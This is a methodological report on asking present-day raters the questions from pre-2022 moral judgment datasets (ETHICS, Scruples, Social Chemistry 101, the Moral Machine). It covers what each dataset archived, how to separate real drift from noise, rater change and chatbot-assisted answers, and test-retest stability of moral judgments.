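# Re-administering pre-2022 moral judgment datasets to present-day raters

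## What it means to ask an old moral question again

Before 2022, researchers in computer science and psychology built several very large collections of ordinary people's moral judgments. Four of the best known are ETHICS, Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports that the Moral Machine dataset contains roughly forty million decisions from people in over two hundred countries. Re-administration means putting the questions from such a collection to people again, years later, and comparing the new answers with the old ones. The usual reason would be to find out whether moral judgments have changed.

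*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects stories from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers say who was in the wrong. In one post, titled "Closing the door in a salespersons face?", the writer saw an insurance salesman at the door, said "Sorry, not interested" before the man could speak, and shut it. A friend thought this was rude, but the writer thought it saved time for the salesman as well. The dataset has seven verdicts on the post, all against the salesman.

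The posts in Scruples date from November 2018 to April 2019. Suppose someone shows the story to a hundred people today and only sixty of them blame the salesman. People may have become more considerate towards door-to-door sellers, but the result could also differ because the hundred are not Reddit commenters or because they picture a different sort of caller. The original seven votes were also weak evidence of what the forum thought. If 80 percent of the forum blamed the salesman, seven commenters judging independently would still all blame him about one time in five.

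In this report, an item is one scenario, action or rule that someone judges. The salesman story is an item, and so is the bare rule "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", which *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses to explain its dataset. A rater is anyone who judges an item, whether a paid crowd worker, a survey participant, a Reddit commenter or a website visitor. A wave is one round of data collection in one period, and the archived judgments are the answers from the original wave.

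Drift is a real change over time in how a defined population judges the same item. A claim about drift needs to name the population, because regular readers of a Reddit forum might turn against the salesman while US adults as a whole do not. A country's judgments can also drift without any individual changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood.

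### What goes into a difference between two waves

The gap between the old and new answers is the observed difference. It breaks down as follows:

observed difference = drift + change in the rater population + change in how the question works + familiarity + model-assisted answers + chance

In terms of the salesman:

- Drift is the part of the gap that would remain if the same kind of people read the same story in the same way, with fresh eyes and no help.
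- Change in the rater population is the part that arises because the new raters are a different kind of people from the old ones, for instance paid survey-takers in place of forum regulars.
- Change in how the question works is the part that arises because the wording, the answer options or the things people imagine when they read the story have shifted, so that the same answer no longer expresses the same attitude.
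- Familiarity is the part that arises because some raters have already met the item, or have seen what other people said about it.
- Model-assisted answers contribute the part that arises because some raters submit, as their own, a response that a language model wrote or helped to write.
- Chance is whatever is left over from the luck of who happened to answer in each wave and what mood they were in.

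This is an accounting identity, so it holds by construction. We can see why by imagining a series of surveys, each differing from the last in one respect. The figures in the table are invented. The middle column gives the share of raters who would blame the salesman if the number of raters were unlimited, so that chance played no part.

| What changes | Share blaming the salesman | Contribution, in points |
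|---|---|---|
| Forum commenters, asked in 2019 | 80% | |
| The same kind of people, asked today | 72% | drift: −8 |
| Today's survey panel takes their place | 77% | rater population: +5 |
| The panel reads the question as people now read it | 76% | question: −1 |
| Some of the panel have met the story before | 78% | familiarity: +2 |
| Some of the answers come from a language model | 81% | model-assisted answers: +3 |
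| Real, finite samples replace unlimited ones | | chance: −1 |

Suppose the 2019 sample happened to land two points above its underlying share, at 82 percent, and the new sample landed one point above its own, also at 82. The observed difference is zero, so an analyst would report no change, even though the other terms had cancelled an eight-point drift. A null result therefore does not prove stability, any more than a large gap proves drift.

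The identity alone cannot estimate any of its terms, because it has one observed number and six unknowns. Each term other than drift needs its own evidence before anyone can subtract it. The split between terms can also depend on the order of the steps. If having seen the story before sways only younger raters, the familiarity term will be larger when the calculation brings in a younger panel first. The total stays the same, but a researcher should fix the order before seeing the results.

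Some of the unwanted terms are not small. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people which of two patients should receive a kidney, up to ten times over two weeks. On the controversial cases, participants departed from their own usual answer around 10 to 18 percent of the time on average. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel across a sample, so the error in a group percentage should be smaller. But the figure shows how much individual answers can vary over a period too short for society to change much.

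In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had people judge a Reddit dilemma, showed some of them how the forum had split, in percentages and without any arguments, and then asked again. Among those who saw the split, 15.9 percent of judgments weakened, meaning that the person switched verdict or lost confidence, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group that did not see it. A rater who remembers how a well-known thread turned out has had at least that much exposure to the forum's opinion, though perhaps years earlier rather than just before rating.

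A rater who first reads a story in a survey today may have seen fewer of other people's verdicts on it than the original raters had, which is the reverse of the usual worry about familiarity. Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that replied directly to the post, partly to keep the judgments independent, but a commenter in 2019 could still read other people's verdicts before writing.

### Why the archive stops before 2022

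OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so judgments from before 2022 come from people whom no widely used chatbot could have influenced, and crowd workers had no such tool to do the task for them. Language models did exist earlier, and Forbes and colleagues trained several on their own data in 2020. But these were research systems, and few people asked them for advice about everyday disputes.

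Chatbots can affect a new wave of ratings in two ways, which the identity separates. If a rater has discussed family disputes with a chatbot for two years and now sees such disputes differently, the rater's own view has changed, which counts as drift whatever the cause. If a rater pastes the survey question into a chatbot and copies out the reply, the answer gives the researcher no information about the rater's own view and belongs under model-assisted answers. A researcher who counted copied replies as drift would mistake a data-quality problem for a change in people's moral views.

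The cut-off provides a baseline, but not every change since then is an effect of AI. There has been a pandemic and a good deal of political change since the salesman post, and either may have affected how people feel about a stranger at the door. It is considerably harder to establish why people's judgments have drifted than to establish that they have.

The baseline matters most where human judgments are used to train or test AI systems, as they have been for years. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model that learned to make moral judgments about everyday situations from five existing datasets, including Social Chemistry, Scruples, and part of ETHICS. The old datasets are also still used for testing. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) runs its experiments on Social Chemistry 101 and the justice section of ETHICS.

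The age of the human answers can confuse the results of such tests. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of 11 language models with the answers of 100 human annotators to 400 rules from Social Chemistry. The models were run in August 2024, but the humans had answered between November 2019 and May 2020. The paper lists this gap among its limitations because norms change. When a model disagrees with the annotators, the archived answers alone cannot show whether the model is out of line with people or people's views have changed in the four years between.

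*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and describes a shift from people writing labels to people checking labels that a machine has proposed. Checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, since disagreeing takes more work. The review warns of a loop in which models train on data that earlier versions of themselves have validated. This loop can form even where a developer believes it is buying fresh human judgment, if chatbots have influenced the raters' views or the raters hand the task to one. If this is happening to moral labels, researchers need something from outside the loop to compare them with, and judgments from before 2022 are an obvious candidate.

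### Drift and moral error

No number of raters could settle whether the salesman deserved the blame. That question belongs to prescriptive ethics, the study of which moral judgments are right. Re-administration belongs entirely to descriptive ethics, the study of the moral judgments people actually make, which is also where Lourie and colleagues place their work.

Suppose blame for the salesman really did fall from 80 percent to 60. People today might have noticed something the forum's members missed, such as the fact that the man was only doing his job and took just a few seconds of anyone's time. Or they might have lost sight of something the members understood, that nobody owes an uninvited seller a hearing. Both groups could also be wrong. The survey data would look identical in every case. Chen and colleagues make the same reservation about their own experiment. They note that everyday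 dilemmas generally have no independently verifiable answer, so the revisions people made to their judgments were not necessarily improvements.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* describes ETHICS as a test of how well a model predicts human ethical judgments in straightforward everyday situations. If people's judgments have changed since the answers to such a test were collected, some of those answers no longer predict what people say, but they were not necessarily moral mistakes. A developer who wants a language model to keep to the older view, or to improve on both the older and newer judgments, needs a moral argument, which a newer survey will not provide.

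### Has anyone done it?

A search in October 2026 found no study that had collected new answers to ETHICS, Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 or the Moral Machine in order to measure change over time. Such a study may well exist, since the search consisted of four queries to a single preprint server and did not cover PubMed, the wider web or the news. The search did find a handful of projects that presented old items to new people for other reasons.

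The closest study is *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which examined whose views the Social Chemistry dataset matches. It collected 11,294 judgments of 300 items from 612 volunteers around the world, using instructions similar to the original ones. The best match was with people from English-speaking countries, whose average answers correlated with the original labels at 0.76. This result is less useful for studying drift because a correlation shows whether two groups rank the items alike. It would be the same if every volunteer had judged every item one notch more harshly than the original raters did. Collection also ran for over a year, up to May 2023, so some answers predate the release of ChatGPT and others follow it.

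*MoCa* (2023) took stories from research papers published between 1976 and 2021 and collected 25 new answers to each through Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants. The purpose was to compare people with language models, not with earlier participants.

Chen and colleagues' study is the nearest in time. It was registered in July 2025 and uses 135 dilemmas from Reddit posts no later than April 2020, each with at least 50 archived verdicts. The 2,159 Prolific participants each judged two dilemmas, giving a verdict on each before seeing the forum's view, which yields about 32 new verdicts per dilemma. The experiment was about social influence, so the analysis compares each person's second answer with their first. Comparing those first answers with the forum's verdicts would be a full re-administration, but the comparison alone could not separate drift from the effect of switching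 from Reddit commenters to paid participants.

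## What the archived datasets recorded and what can be asked again

To repeat an old survey closely, a researcher needs the text that people read, the question they answered, the options they were given and the number who chose each option. It also helps to know who those people were. Computer scientists built most of the old moral datasets to train and test language models, and had no reason to plan for a second wave. They kept the text of the items, but their records of the answers range from full counts to a single label.

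### ETHICS

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built ETHICS in the spring of 2020 and describe it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote most of its more than 130,000 examples. The workers were English speakers, mainly from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and had to pass a test before writing any examples. The researchers wanted clear cases, so they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

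The dataset has five parts, with names taken from moral philosophy. After one worker wrote an item, other workers labelled it again, and the researchers discarded it unless enough of those workers agreed.

| Part of ETHICS | What the workers judged | Agreement needed to keep the item |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality (short items) | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 4 of 5 workers |
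| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable, or whether a duty follows from a role | 4 of 5 workers |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits the person in the scenario | 3 of 3 workers |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant | A majority of 7 workers, on every neighbouring pair in a set |

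Someone looking for drift would probably start with the commonsense morality part, where raters say directly whether a person did wrong. In the utilitarianism part, workers said which experience a typical American would find more pleasant, so a change in those answers might have little to do with morality.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that they did not save the raw data, so the individual votes are gone, and the dataset does not identify groups of people by age or gender. For a short commonsense item, a researcher today knows that at least four of five workers agreed with the label, but not whether the fifth did. If 85 percent of new raters agree with it, support may have fallen from 99 percent, or it may have been 85 percent all along. The researchers also discarded disputed items, which makes the archived labels look more settled than moral judgments in general. They published the forms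 for writing items but not the relabelling question, so anyone repeating the survey would need to ask them for it or write a new one.

About 11,000 of the commonsense items are longer and come from r/AmItheAsshole. In one, a man out of work for over a year pretends to his friends and family that he has found a job, and spends his days in a library 45 minutes from home. The label is that he was clearly in the wrong. The researchers counted the upvotes (clicks of approval from Reddit users) on each comment with a clear verdict as votes for that verdict. They kept a post if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent of them agreed. A single comment with 100 upvotes could meet both conditions if no other comment gave a different verdict.

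They also collected about 1,000 posts on which the votes split between 40 and 60 percent, such as one from someone who accepted a promotion without consulting their girlfriend. These posts have no label, but a researcher knows roughly how the forum divided, which makes them more informative in one respect than the labelled items.

Hendrycks and colleagues ran one small repeat themselves, in which ten workers in India judged each short commonsense item in the test set. The majority answer matched the original label 93.9 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than from different values. As a rough comparison for a new wave, if US raters today reversed 6 percent of the labels, the change would be no larger than the one found in 2020 by using raters in another country. ETHICS also has a second, "hard" test set,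 made up of items on which two small language models made the largest errors, so a sample from it would not represent the dataset as a whole.

### Scruples

The larger part of Scruples, called the Anecdotes, consists of full Reddit posts like the one about the salesman. It contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts. The median story has eight verdicts, but a few have thousands, which raises the average to 19.

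People on the forum can edit a post after others criticize it, so Lourie and colleagues took each story from a copy that an automated account leaves in the comments, and dropped any story whose copy they could not find. A new rater can therefore read the story as its author first submitted it.

The answers are harder to reproduce because forum commenters typed their verdicts as abbreviations or phrases, which software then sorted into five categories. In the part of the data that the researchers break down, 54.4 percent of verdicts blamed the other person, 29.8 percent blamed the post's author, 8.9 percent blamed nobody, 4.8 percent blamed everybody and 2.1 percent asked for more information. When the researchers checked a sample of 625 comments by hand, they found that the software had caught 94 percent of the verdicts against the other person but only 86 percent of those that blamed nobody.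 Correcting for such errors would raise the share for "nobody" from 8.9 to nearly 10 percent. A new survey with tick-boxes would avoid these errors, so it could show a slight rise in that answer even if opinions had not changed.

Scruples provides only the verdict totals for each story. It does not link a commenter's verdicts across stories or give commenters' age, sex or country.

The smaller part, the Dilemmas, is closer to an ordinary survey. Lourie and colleagues reduced the stories to short phrases describing what the author did, paired the phrases at random and asked Mechanical Turk workers which action was less ethical. One pair compares telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers thought the library action was worse. There are 10,000 pairs, most with five answers each and the rest with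 ten.

The researchers screened workers before they could contribute, using a statistical method that scores people by how well they agree with one another. A new wave without this screening would probably look more divided than the old one, even if opinions had not changed. The random pairing is also a problem because, as Lourie and colleagues note, the two actions may be unrelated and often neither is clearly worse.

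For 20 of the pairs, the researchers collected answers from 1,000 additional workers. This reduced the margin of error for the percentage choosing one action to about 3 points, whereas a percentage based on five answers could easily be 40 points off. A further analysis used each worker's whole set of answers, so individual records existed in 2020 and are worth requesting for a repeat.

### How the forum reaches a verdict

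Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole choose from four main tags: "You're the Asshole" (YTA), "Not the Asshole" (NTA), "Everyone Sucks Here" (ESH) and "No Assholes Here" (NAH). Eighteen hours after a post goes up, the forum attaches an official verdict. According to the usual account, the comment with the most upvotes decides the verdict. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) describes a different rule, under which the software adds up the upvotes for all comments with each tag and the tag with the highest total wins.

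The two rules can produce opposite results. Suppose ten commenters blame the poster and receive 20 upvotes each, while two commenters defend the poster and receive 90 and 10. If we count commenters, as Lourie and colleagues did, 83 percent blame the poster. If we count upvotes, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, 67 percent go to comments that blame the poster. But the top comment clears the poster, and under the usual rule the official verdict would too. A researcher who compares a new survey with Reddit's judgments has to choose one of these measures, and that choice alone could create an apparent change or hide a real one.

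There is also the question of whether the votes are separate opinions at all. Goglia and colleagues collected 6,366 threads with about 6.4 million comments, roughly half of which gave no verdict. They then took the 4,695 threads that had at least 50 comments after the official verdict appeared, and compared the verdicts that people gave before and after it. To measure disagreement in a thread they used entropy:

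H = −Σ p(j) log p(j)

Here p(j) is the share of the thread's verdicts that went to tag j. The researchers rescaled the result so that it is 0 when everyone gives the same verdict and 1 when the verdicts divide equally among all the tags.

The researchers expected people either to follow the official verdict or to react against it, and they found a limited reaction against it. Later commenters agreed with the verdict's general direction, favourable or unfavourable, but moved away from its specific tag. A shift from "Not the Asshole" to "No Assholes Here" would fit this pattern. People also gave fewer verdicts once the official one was visible, and their comments contained more persuasive language.

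Only about 1 percent of users returned to give a new verdict after the official one, so the comparison is mostly between early and late arrivals, who may be different kinds of people. Goglia and colleagues tried to address this by looking for a sudden jump at the 18-hour mark, using comments within 12 hours on either side, and by repeating their main analysis with false cut-off times. These checks make it easier to attribute a change to the official verdict, but the earlier comments were still not independent, because people could read one another's comments from the start. Upvotes have a similar weakness. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) describes them as prone to path dependency, meaning that early votes can affect later ones.

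Even slight dependence between votes greatly reduces the information in a large count. If every pair of n votes has correlation r, the votes are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.02, a thousand votes on a post would be worth about 48 independent votes. Nobody has established that 0.02 is right for this forum, but the example shows why a thousand Reddit votes should not count as a survey of a thousand people.

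The 135 dilemmas that Chen and colleagues used in their experiment may be the best starting point for a repeat using Reddit posts. They have 54,827 archived judgments, or about 406 each, compared with a median of eight in Scruples. Other collections of threads may include comments posted after the release of ChatGPT, so researchers who use them need to check the dates.

### Social Chemistry 101

Forbes and colleagues began with 104,000 situations, each a sentence or a headline. About 62,000 were titles of Reddit posts, and the rest came from a collection of simple everyday stories and from the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. The r/AmItheAsshole titles came from the data behind Scruples, and ETHICS drew on the same forum, so the same quarrel could appear in all three datasets. If re-administering all three showed the same change, the three results might not be independent.

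Workers on Mechanical Turk read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb it brought to mind. Each rule is a judgment attached to an action and has to make sense to someone who has not read the situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge". The full dataset has 292,000 rules.

Workers then answered a set of questions about each rule. Four of them look useful for a repeat:

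- **Agreement:** "What portion of people probably agree that" the rule is true? The options were under 1 percent, about 5–25 percent, about 50 percent, about 75–90 percent and over 90 percent.
- **Judgment:** Which of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", best matches the judgment that the rule makes about the action?
- **Cultural pressure:** How much pressure do you, or people you know, feel about the action? There were five options, from strong pressure against it to strong pressure for it.
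- **Legality:** How legal is the action where you live? The options were illegal, legal, and something in between for laws that the authorities often do not enforce.

None of these questions asks for the rater's own moral opinion. Suppose a worker sees nothing wrong with running a blender at 5am. Given the rule that it is rude, the worker should still mark the rule's judgment as "bad", because the instructions are to record what the rule means. The worker might also say that over 90 percent of people would agree with the rule. If raters in a new wave gave a lower figure, their beliefs about other people's views would have changed. That is worth knowing, but it could happen without anyone's own view of blenders changing.

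Most of the 292,000 rules have answers from just one worker. The exception is a set of 400, drawn equally from the four sources, that Galarnyk and colleagues compared with language models. Fifty workers judged each of these rules. The public files omit demographic information, but Galarnyk and colleagues, like others before them, obtained it by writing to the dataset's creators. The records include gender, age and income, and all the workers lived in the United States. These details matter for a comparison because Forbes and colleagues found that women and people in more urban areas tended to give higher estimates of agreement.

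Fifty answers are enough to show a spread of opinion, though the margin of error on a percentage can still reach 14 points. Galarnyk and colleagues measured the workers' agreement on the 400 rules using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and got −0.032. Alpha can be low when most items receive similar answers, so this does not mean that people answered at random. It does suggest that a repeat should compare the whole spread of answers across many rules and put little weight on the most popular answer to any one rule.

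New raters would also need similar preparation. Forbes and colleagues used 137 workers across the whole project, 89 percent of them white and 55 percent women. The workers took a paid test, then completed a trial period in which the researchers read all their rules, and afterwards received feedback on each batch. Ordinary survey participants who see the questions for the first time may use the scales differently.

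### The Moral Machine

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that each session on the main part of the Moral Machine website consisted of 13 dilemmas. In each one, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses which of two groups will die. The software assembled the groups at random from 20 kinds of character. At the time of that paper, 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices. The roughly forty million choices in the final dataset came from 2.3 million people, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). That is about 17 choices each, slightly more than one session.

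*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists nine attributes that vary across the dilemmas: age, gender, social status, physical fitness, species, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, the number of characters, whether the car has to swerve, and whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians. Because these attributes are combined at random, researchers can isolate the effect of one without finding two otherwise identical dilemmas.

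The usual measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, it is:

AMCE = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

Both probabilities are averages over all the combinations of the other attributes. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains that the AMCE runs from −1 to 1, and that 0 means the attribute makes no systematic difference. The worldwide AMCE for sparing the young is 0.49. In a dilemma between young people and old people, only one group can be spared, so the two probabilities add up to 1. An AMCE of 0.49 therefore means that people spared the young about 74.5 percent of the time and the old about 25.5 percent.

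A new study could reproduce all nine worldwide AMCEs. The code is public, and *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) used it to calculate the same nine quantities from language models' answers. The AMCEs for individual countries are also public, so a researcher could repeat the study in just one country.

Repeating the survey would not require millions of people. If 1,000 people each completed a session, and one dilemma in six tested age, they would make about 2,200 choices between young and old. The margin of error on the AMCE would be roughly 0.04, or somewhat more because each person contributes several choices. However, the new dilemmas would have to mix the attributes in the same proportions as the old ones. If people care less about age when the pedestrians are breaking the law, a survey with more jaywalkers will produce a smaller AMCE for age.

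Some of the other published numbers are less suitable. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* also describes country scores rescaled so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. These scores would not change if every country's preference for the young fell by the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* uses a single number for the distance between two sets of nine AMCEs. That number would show that preferences had changed between waves, but not which ones or in which direction.

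The main obstacle is that a researcher cannot recruit the original group of raters again. They were people who came across a website and chose to take part. The results by country let a researcher compare old and new raters from the same country, but the two groups can still differ in age, education and interest in self-driving cars.

### How close a repeat can come

The table brings together the parts of each resource that a new study might use.

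| Resource | When people answered | What they judged | Judgments per item | Raters | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, written items | Spring 2020 | Depends on the part; for commonsense items, whether the act was clearly wrong | 3 to 7 | Mechanical Turk workers, English-speaking | Final label only; no demographics |
| ETHICS, long Reddit items | Up to spring 2020 | Whether the author was in the wrong | At least 100 upvotes | Reddit users | Final label, or a near-even split |
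| Scruples Anecdotes | From November 2018; posts up to April 2019 | Who was in the wrong, with five verdicts | Median of 8 | Reddit commenters | Totals per story; no demographics |
| Scruples Dilemmas | By August 2020 | Which of two actions is less ethical | 5 or 10; about 1,000 for 20 pairs | Screened Mechanical Turk workers | Totals per pair; individual records existed for the 20 pairs |
| Reddit dilemmas used by Chen and colleagues | Posts up to April 2020 | Which of two opposing verdicts is right | About 406 on average | Reddit commenters | Distribution of verdicts |
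| Social Chemistry, 400 rules | November 2019 to May 2020 | Share of people who would agree, among other questions | 50 | 100 trained US workers | Answers; demographics from the creators on request |
| Moral Machine | Under way by 2017; main results in 2018 | Which group a car should spare | Varies, as chance generates the dilemmas | Website visitors in 233 countries | AMCEs worldwide and by country; analysis code |

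The 400 Social Chemistry rules can be repeated most closely. The wording and answer options are available, there are enough answers to compare distributions, and a researcher who obtains the demographic records can look for similar raters. However, the agreement question concerns other people's opinions. A new study could add a question about the rater's own view, but there would be no archived answers to compare the results with.

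Researchers could also closely repeat the 20 heavily judged pairs from the Dilemmas if Lourie and colleagues can supply the original form and screening procedure. Raters were asked for their own opinions on these pairs, and the old percentages are precise. But twenty random pairs, some as odd as the toddler and the parsley, are too few to represent everyday morality. The Moral Machine's task and calculation can be repeated closely, but the new participants would match the original ones less closely.

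A survey can only loosely repeat how Reddit verdicts were collected. A survey participant would read the salesman story alone and tick a box, whereas a commenter picked it out of a feed and wrote for an audience. To reproduce the original setting, researchers would have to post the old stories to the forum as if they were new, deceiving everyone who replied.

ETHICS, too, allows only a loose repeat, although its raters were paid workers, who are easier to match. Asking new raters can identify labels that most people now reject, but not whether support for the remaining labels has weakened, because nobody kept the original votes.

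## How much answers differ when nothing has changed

Some people who judge an action wrong this week will judge it acceptable next week, without having learned anything new about it. If two different groups of fifty people answer the same question on the same day, their percentages will rarely match. Both effects can produce a difference between old and new ratings by chance, so a claim of drift requires a larger difference than they would explain.

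Test-retest stability is how consistently people answer the same questions when researchers ask them again after a short interval. An interval of days or weeks is best because society has little time to change.

### The same dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave mostly British participants from Prolific six sacrificial dilemmas, stories where someone can save several people by causing one death. Participants rated whether the character should do it, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 for neither. They answered twice, 6 to 8 days apart, and the researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that fewer people would recognise the stories. After removing anyone who failed an attention check, the researchers had 288 people. They invited these people back for a third wave after another 6 to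 8 days, and 241 gave usable answers.

The table shows how many people changed their rating at all and how many switched sides, meaning they crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| What the character could do | Changed rating, waves 1 to 2 | Switched sides, waves 1 to 2 | Changed rating, waves 2 to 3 | Switched sides, waves 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a healthy patient for organs | 30% | 8% | 26% | 6% |
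| Push a man in front of a runaway railroad car | 48% | 10% | 39% | 7% |
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the group | 51% | 12% | 46% | 10% |
| Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 55% | 16% | 44% | 17% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the rest can escape | 55% | 16% | 50% | 15% |
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 56% | 20% | 52% | 16% |
| Average | 49% | 14% | 43% | 12% |

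About one person in seven switched sides on a typical dilemma within a week. The average switch covered 3.6 points, so most were larger than a move from 3 to 5. Another 5 percent moved onto the midpoint and 6 percent moved off it. More than half of the participants switched on at least one dilemma and only about 5 percent switched on three or more, so carelessness by a few people does not explain the pattern.

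Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether people had changed their minds for reasons, for instance after discussing a dilemma with a friend. Such changes should usually last, but people who switched sides between the first two waves had about five times the odds of switching again between the second and third, returning to their original side.

In the third wave, 16 percent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one of them. These participants accounted for only 19 percent of the switches between the first two waves. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking did not switch more often. Two measures of reflective thinking had weak effects in opposite directions, and one of them was an unreliable short form.

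Some people may still have had reasons for switching. People are poor at reporting why they changed their minds, and someone could find a good argument one week and a better counter-argument the next. But the cause hardly matters for a repeat survey, because whatever made one person in seven switch within a week would presumably also affect answers collected years apart. A similar amount of switching between the two surveys is therefore no evidence of drift.

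### Choosing the same patient twice

Boerstler and colleagues' study of kidney transplant choices tested the same people more often. In the larger of its two experiments, 82 people signed up, and the analysis covered the 52 who answered at least half the questions. Each of the ten sessions contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients swapped left to right and their details reordered.

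Three of the six comparisons had an obvious answer, and on those, more than 99 percent of participants' answers matched their own usual choice of patient. On the three contested comparisons, 86 to 88 percent did. In the smaller experiment, which had 19 participants and simpler patient descriptions, the figures for the harder comparisons were 90 to 95 percent.

Accidental clicks probably contributed little to the instability. In the larger experiment, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained, and found more instability when those weights made the two patients nearly equal.

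These rates are not directly comparable with the switching rates for the dilemmas. Someone who picks their usual patient 86 percent of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The figure for a group is lower if some members always pick the same patient, but the contested kidney choices were, if anything, less stable than answers to the dilemmas.

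Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight listed features favoured the same patient. Since 1,410 people started the study, these 404 may be more conscientious than most survey participants, and the true rates of departure could be higher.

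Some short-term change may not be noise. In the same study, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone.

Both kidney studies suggest that a researcher should not apply one error rate to every item. Raters will probably change their answers from week to week less often on ETHICS, which kept only items that most of its raters agreed on, than on a collection of Reddit quarrels that divided the forum.

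### Are short moral statements any steadier?

Sacrificial dilemmas force a choice between two terrible outcomes, so people might waver over them more than over ordinary moral claims. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis from the same project, Rehren (2020) compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires made up partly of short statements. One statement, "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal", is similar in form to the rules in Social Chemistry.

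Rehren had individual answers from 127 people who completed one of the questionnaires three times. From one round to the next, an average of 10 to 20 percent of them, depending on the moral topic, switched between agreeing and disagreeing. The averages for the dilemmas were 14 and 12 percent. Correlations between the first and second answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.87 on the questionnaires, and the correlation for the dilemmas was 0.67.

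The comparison is rough because the 127 people had a year or more between rounds, and so had more time to change their minds. Some of the questionnaire correlations are also for averages of several answers, which are steadier than single answers. But the thesis gives no reason to expect that replacing stories with bare rules would solve the problem.

None of these studies included anything like the salesman story, so applying their rates to everyday disputes involves some guesswork. A new survey could measure its own rate by having the same raters answer some items again a week or two later.

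### When individual changes cancel

People can change their answers without changing the population average. In a group of 1,000 people, 700 might approve of an action, and 140 of the 1,000 might give the opposite answer a week later. If 70 people switch in each direction, approval stays at 70 percent. If 100 switch to disapproval and 40 to approval, it falls to 64 percent, although 14 percent of the group switched in both cases.

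Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of individuals' answers but not of the group's pooled answers. In one contested comparison, patient A received 52.9 percent of all choices, while participants chose the patient they usually favored 86.4 percent of the time. They argue that so much individual instability makes it hard to be certain that the group prefers patient A. But individual instability does not seem to be the main problem, because random wavering averages out with enough people. The result is uncertain mainly because the lead is small and there were only 52 participants.

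When each person answers once, the usual margin of error already includes individual instability, so adding it again would count it twice. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share who approve. At 70 percent approval, this is 0.21. If 14 percent of people switch answers between two occasions and the approval rate stays the same, the variance due to people disagreeing with themselves is half of 0.14, or 0.07. This is one third of the total, and the rest comes from people disagreeing with one another. Asking each person many times could remove only the first part.

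### How far apart two samples can be

Sampling error is the difference between a sample's percentage and the percentage in the population it came from. For two independent waves, the 95 percent margin on the difference between them is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of raters who approve in each wave, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters. With 50 raters per wave and 70 percent approval in both, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0042 + 0.0042), or about 18 percentage points. A measured fall in approval of a single item from 70 percent to 55 percent would be within that margin, so it could occur without any drift.

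Recruiting more raters today has limited benefit, because it cannot make the archived sample more precise. With 1,000 new raters and 50 archived ones, the margin of error is still 13 points, nearly all of it from the archived sample.

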